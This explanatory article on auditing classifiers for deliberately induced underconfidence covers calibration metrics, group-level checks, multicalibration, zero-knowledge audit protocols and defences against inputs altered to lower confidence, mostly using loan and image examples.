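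## Checking whether low confidence is warranted

When a lender sends a loan applicant to a burdensome manual review because its model reported low confidence, the applicant can't tell whether that low confidence is warranted or was deliberately trained into the model. An auditor can find out by comparing the model's accuracy with its confidence for the applicant's group. The usual summary figures can hide a gap between the two, so the auditor has to know which cases to examine.

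### How an average hides a region

Suppose a lender's model makes predictions for 1,000 applicants, and the lender has lowered the model's confidence for 50 of them. The model is right about all 50 with an average confidence of 0.43, and it is perfectly calibrated on the other 950. The 50 applicants add 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.0285 to the expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor who accepts an ECE of up to 0.03 would pass the model, even though its confidence for these applicants is too low by an average of 0.57.

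Checking each confidence bin separately is better. If the 50 applicants have a bin to themselves, its error is 0.57. But the bin may also contain people for whom low confidence is warranted. Suppose it includes 150 other applicants for whom confidence and accuracy are both 0.43. The whole bin then has an accuracy of 0.57 and an average confidence of 0.43, so its error is only 0.14. To see the full gap, the auditor has to calculate accuracy and confidence for the 50 applicants alone.

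ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so the auditor should also calculate accuracy minus average confidence within each group. A positive value means underconfidence.

Some researchers average this signed gap over all the bins. Positive and negative gaps then cancel, and the result is just overall accuracy minus overall confidence, which can be computed without bins. The sign is also easy to get wrong. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) both define a signed score whose printed formula has the opposite sign to their explanation of it.

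### Checking groups, and finding ones nobody named

An auditor with labelled cases and the model's outputs can check a lender's model as follows:

1. List the groups that might be at risk, such as legally protected groups and any group that the lender sends to review unusually often.
2. For each group, compare accuracy with average confidence.
3. Repeat the comparison within each confidence bin, since errors can cancel inside a group as well.
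4. Among the cases sent to review, compare the model's accuracy between groups.

The last step comes closest to measuring the actual harm. If the model's predictions are right for 94% of the reviewed applicants in one group and 60% in another, its low confidence is much less justified for the first group.

An auditor can detect a large gap between confidence and accuracy with very few cases. If the model were right 43% of the time when it reported a confidence of 0.43, the chance of it being right about ten applicants out of ten would be 0.43¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. Small gaps take far more data, since an auditor may need about 1,100 cases in a confidence bin to measure its accuracy with a standard error of 0.015.

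Running more checks also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 groups and ten bins there are 200 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level a well-calibrated model would fail about ten by chance. A stricter level of 0.05/200 avoids most false alarms. But if 10,000 cases are spread evenly over the 200 cells, each has only 50, and at an accuracy of 0.8 the auditor could then reliably flag only gaps above about 0.2. It is therefore better to pick a few groups for good reasons and collect plenty of data on each.

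Multicalibration turns this kind of check into a formal requirement. For a chosen collection of groups and a tolerance α, it requires

|accuracy − average confidence| ≤ α

in every bin of every group. The groups can overlap, so one applicant may count as young, self-employed and both at once. A model can meet the requirement for young applicants and for self-employed applicants but fail it for young self-employed ones, so the collection has to include the combinations that matter.

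Nobody can list every possible group, but a second model can search for miscalibrated ones. Rabanser describes a link that Gollakota and colleagues established in 2025 between multicalibration and a model's ability to predict its own loss. If a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier must be miscalibrated on some group of inputs.

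In the willow experiment, a classifier classified 92% of willows correctly, but its target confidence on them was 0.19. A second model that learned to recognise willows would estimate the chance of a correct prediction at 0.92. If a correct prediction is scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean squared error is 0.07 for that estimate and 0.61 for the classifier's own confidence. The auditor can then look for what the inputs where the two estimates differ most have in common. The second model needs its own training data, and the auditor should compare the estimates on new cases, because the second model could otherwise have a lower error just from memorising its training data.

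Classifiers that were not trained to be underconfident often fail this test too. Rabanser compared four kinds of confidence score, and only those from ensembles and from networks trained with a method that relabels doubtful examples reliably predicted the model's own loss. Scores from ordinary networks didn't, with or without temperature scaling. A failed test therefore shows that the confidence is wrong somewhere, but not that anyone lowered it on purpose.

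### What the experiments found

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration on the same five datasets where lowering confidence had barely changed accuracy. In the next table, the targeted bin is the one that contains the target confidence. The last column is the accuracy in the region minus the target confidence, on the assumption that training reached its target on average.

| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Error in targeted bin | Gap in the region |
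|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

ECE rose on every dataset, but on Credit and Adult it stayed below 0.03, which is lower than the ECE of the untouched classifiers on the other three datasets. An auditor who looked only at ECE would have no reason to single out the loan model.

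The targeted bin gives a much clearer signal, especially for images. The signal is weaker on Credit and Adult because both have only two classes, so confidence can't fall below 0.5. The target was 0.60 or 0.55, and many genuinely uncertain cases have similar confidence. With 20 classes, a prediction rarely has confidence of 0.19 without the manipulation. Checking by group is therefore much more sensitive than checking by bin for two-class decisions such as loans, which are often the ones that matter most to people. On Adult, about 50 cases from the region would be enough for the gap to reach three standard errors.

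The region accounts for only part of the rise in ECE on the synthetic points. It holds 5.3% of the data and could add about 0.03, but ECE rose by 0.058. Rabanser and colleagues still found slight underconfidence after removing every case in the region from the reference data, probably because the effect spilled over to cases just outside it. An auditor who suspects that one group was targeted should therefore check similar people outside it, who may also face extra reviews.

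### An unexplained figure

The CIFAR-100 result is much harder to explain. As noted earlier, changing the output on 1% of images can raise ECE by at most 0.02, but ECE rose by 0.116. The realistic limit is even lower, because willows with a gap of 0.73 add only about 0.007. Rabanser and colleagues do not explain the size of the rise. They list a reference dataset of 10,000 images, 1% of them willows, which is the normal composition.

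If those numbers are right, confidence must have changed on other images. The other 99% would need an ECE of at least 0.17, up from about 0.07. Spill-over onto similar images can't produce this by itself, because all the trees together are 5% of the data and would add less than 0.04 to the ECE even if every tree had the same gap as the willows.

The results for a uniform target are also evidence against widespread spill-over. Training the outputs for willows towards a uniform target should disturb the outputs for other images at least as much as training them towards a label-biased one. But ECE with the uniform target was only 0.070, almost the same as before.

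A sample with many more willows would fit the reported ECE values better. If about 18% of the images were willows, ECE should be 0.185, 0.126 and 0.075 for targets in which the correct class leads the others by e = 0.15, 0.5 and 0.8. The reported values are 0.182, 0.128 and 0.068. The accuracy figures, however, fit a share of about 1%. When the uniform target reduced accuracy on willows to near chance, overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, whereas with 18% willows it would have fallen by about 15. ECE and accuracy may have come from different samples, but this is a guess based on the pattern of the numbers.

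Rabanser and colleagues published the notebook for their image experiments. Someone could probably settle the question by rerunning it, counting how many willows are included in the ECE calculation, and measuring ECE separately on willows and on everything else. Until then, the rise of 0.116 is a poor guide to how visible a 1% region would be in an ordinary audit. The large error in the targeted bin is easier to explain, since willows would make up most of a bin that few other images fall into.

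### When accuracy falls along with confidence

A calibration check can miss a region if training has lowered both confidence and accuracy there. With the uniform target, accuracy and confidence in the region were both about one third on the synthetic points, so the error in that bin was only 0.03. Across the five datasets, the uniform target raised ECE by just 0.004 to 0.014.

The model's confidence in such a region matches its current accuracy, but the model could have been much more accurate there. The auditor therefore also has to check accuracy by group. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because on Credit it fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, even though accuracy in the region dropped to about chance.

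Low accuracy in a group doesn't prove tampering either, since some cases are hard to predict. To check whether these are, the auditor can train an independent classifier on labelled data with the same inputs. If it classifies 90% of the group correctly while the lender's model does no better than chance, the inputs contained enough information for a good prediction. If the independent classifier also fails, the evidence against the lender is much weaker.

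### Proving the results without revealing the model

All these checks assume that the auditor sees the model's true outputs. But a lender may refuse to hand over a valuable model, and an auditor can't simply trust confidence scores supplied by the company under investigation. Rabanser and colleagues address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company uses it to prove that its secret model is well calibrated on a reference dataset.

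The lender and the auditor agree on the number of bins and a tolerance α, and the auditor supplies labelled reference cases. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The lender commits to a model, which fixes its weights without showing them to the auditor.
2. For each reference case, the lender proves that the committed model produces the claimed probabilities.
3. The protocol assigns each case to a bin by its confidence and keeps three secret totals per bin: the number of cases, the number of correct predictions and the sum of the confidences.
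4. For every bin, it checks that α × cases is at least |correct predictions − sum of confidences|.
5. It reveals only whether every bin passed.

The fourth step compares accuracy with average confidence in the usual way, but multiplies both by the number of cases to avoid division. In the bin with 50 applicants, the model's confidence is 0.43 and all its predictions are correct, so the difference is 50 − 21.5 = 28.5. With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the model fails the check.

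Implementations of the test should follow this inequality rather than the note beside it in Rabanser's thesis, which takes the absolute difference for each case before averaging. By that measure, a perfectly calibrated bin with a confidence of 0.8 would have an error of 0.32.

The lender can't alter the secret values during the audit because each one has a matching tag. For a value x, the lender holds x and a tag M, while the auditor holds two secret keys, K and Δ. They satisfy

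M = K + Δ × x

If the lender later claims a different x, it also needs a different M, which it can't calculate without knowing Δ. The arithmetic uses a large finite set of numbers, so the lender is extremely unlikely to guess the right M. The sum of two tags is a valid tag for the sum of their values, with the sum of the two K keys, so adding up confidences takes very little computation. Most of the computation goes into proving that the network produced its outputs correctly.

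That part becomes very slow for large networks. Rabanser and colleagues simulated both parties on a laptop for the synthetic and tabular data, and estimated the running time for images. The totals below multiply their time per case by the number of cases in each reference dataset, assuming the cases run one after another.

| Dataset | Reference cases | Time per case | Total time | Data exchanged |
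|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 420 | 0.03 s | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 s | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | under 333 s | under 39 days | under 13 TB |

The computation is easily manageable for a small model that scores loan applications. For images, the auditor would need several machines or a smaller reference dataset. A smaller dataset is often reasonable if the auditor suspects a particular group. Checking 100 photographs of willows would take less than ten hours and provide much more evidence about willows than checking 100 random images, only about one of which would show a willow.

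The calibration check is needed even with a proof that the network ran correctly, because a lender can build lowered confidence into the weights. The network would then report low confidence even though every calculation was correct. A proof that the lender trained the model properly would help, but according to Rabanser and colleagues such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

The audit also covers only the committed model. To protect real applicants, the lender must prove that each later decision came from that model, which again takes 0.42 seconds for a model like the one for Credit. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues raise a similar problem with fairness audits in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. A certificate for a fixed dataset gives no guarantee if the population changes or the provider misbehaves, so the auditor should repeat the audit on recent cases.

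### The reference data and the tolerance

A calibration check can't find a problem in a region that the reference data don't cover. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the region's cases from the data, detection became steadily less reliable on every dataset. A random sample can also miss a rare group by chance. If a group is 1% of the population, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including nobody from it. The auditor should therefore oversample small groups and report each group's results separately, so that the oversampling doesn't distort the overall figures.

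The protocol can use a hidden dataset from the company, which is cheaper and may suit a hospital checking its own supplier. But in an adversarial audit, the auditor should collect the cases independently, because a company that chooses the data could leave out the people it has harmed.

In lending, an auditor may lack the most important labels, because an applicant who gives up during a burdensome review never takes out the loan and nobody learns whether they would have repaid it. Data on completed loans would then under-represent the people the audit should protect. An auditor could look for similar applicants who borrowed from other lenders, but those borrowers may differ from the applicants who gave up in ways that affect repayment.

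Choosing the tolerance α is also difficult. Rabanser and colleagues mention 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic range for ECE, but the protocol applies α to every bin, and the largest bin error is always at least as large as ECE, which is an average of the bin errors. The untouched CIFAR-100, UTKFace and synthetic classifiers had ECEs of 0.066, 0.067 and 0.033 even after temperature scaling, so all three would fail at α = 0.03.

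Raising α to 0.1 for every bin would let the Adult model with lowered confidence pass in its targeted bin, where the error was 0.092. Auditors would do better to measure the bin errors of comparable honest models first, then allow for sampling error in each bin. The protocol has no minimum bin size, so one correct prediction at a confidence of 0.55, alone in its bin, produces an error of 0.45 and makes the whole model fail. Auditors should merge very small bins or set a wider tolerance for them.

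Models can also be badly underconfident when nobody intended it. Ledda and colleagues tested 23 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On unaltered images, accuracy exceeded confidence by at least 0.06 in 21 of them, and by 0.39 in the most extreme case. All 21 would fail at α = 0.03, although nobody had trained them to treat a particular group differently.

A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, as Rabanser and colleagues stress. An investigator can check whether the underconfidence affects everyone or mainly one group, whether earlier versions of the model had it, and whether it disappears after recalibration on familiar data. General underconfidence suggests that the training method is the cause. A large gap in one group is more suspicious if calibration is normal elsewhere, but it can also arise because the model had little training data for that group. Even an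 unintended gap subjects people to unnecessary reviews, so the company should correct it.

### Inputs altered to make a model unsure

Someone outside the company can also cause unwarranted doubt by altering the input. In an example from Cheng, Modi and colleagues, a network correctly recognised a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 to each pixel, it still recognised the dog, but with only 2.3% confidence. An attacker who did this to many medical images could flood a hospital with unnecessary reviews. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in networks that classify points in a graph, such as accounts linked by transactions.

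An audit on clean reference data won't reveal low confidence caused by altered inputs, because the model may be perfectly calibrated. The auditor also has to test altered copies of the reference cases. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested a wide range of defences and recalibration methods, including two designed to counter such attacks, and found significant limitations in them.

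Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training already provides a good defence. It makes it harder for an attacker to push an image towards the boundary between classes, where confidence is lowest. But it also lowers confidence on clean images. For two classes, they derive the network's best output as

p = q − β(2q − 1)

where q is the true probability of the more likely class and β is how far an attacker can move the output. If q = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the network does best with a confidence of 0.77, so it is underconfident by 0.18 before anyone attacks it.

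An attack that lowered confidence had a moderate effect on 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks, raising the median of accuracy minus confidence from 0.19 on clean images to 0.30. Because all the networks were robust, the comparison doesn't show how much of their resistance comes from adversarial training. One network hardly changed, but Ledda and colleagues consider that result unreliable because the network's design can stop this kind of attack from finding useful changes.

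More recent results are less encouraging for ordinary adversarial training. Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to attacks that lower confidence without changing the prediction. They designed two new attacks, one that splits the model's confidence between two classes and one that spreads it over all of them. Their approach was more effective than the best existing attack in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network.

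Their defence, underconfidence adversarial training, trains the network to withstand these attacks by generating them during training. Of the defences they compared on CIFAR-10, it was the most robust to every underconfidence attack. It also resisted ordinary attacks, which try to change the predicted class, at least as well as standard adversarial training did, while using half as many gradient steps. The two groups' findings are compatible if adversarial training limits the damage from the attacks Ledda and colleagues used but not from stronger ones designed later.

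Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Emde and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calculate limits on how bad calibration can get when an attacker alters the inputs. They derive exact formulas for the limits on the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), but only approximate ones for expected calibration error (ECE). They also show that training on attacks against calibration can improve calibration. These limits are useful to a hospital worried about altered scans, but they apply to averages over a dataset, so an auditor would still need to calculate them separately for each group.
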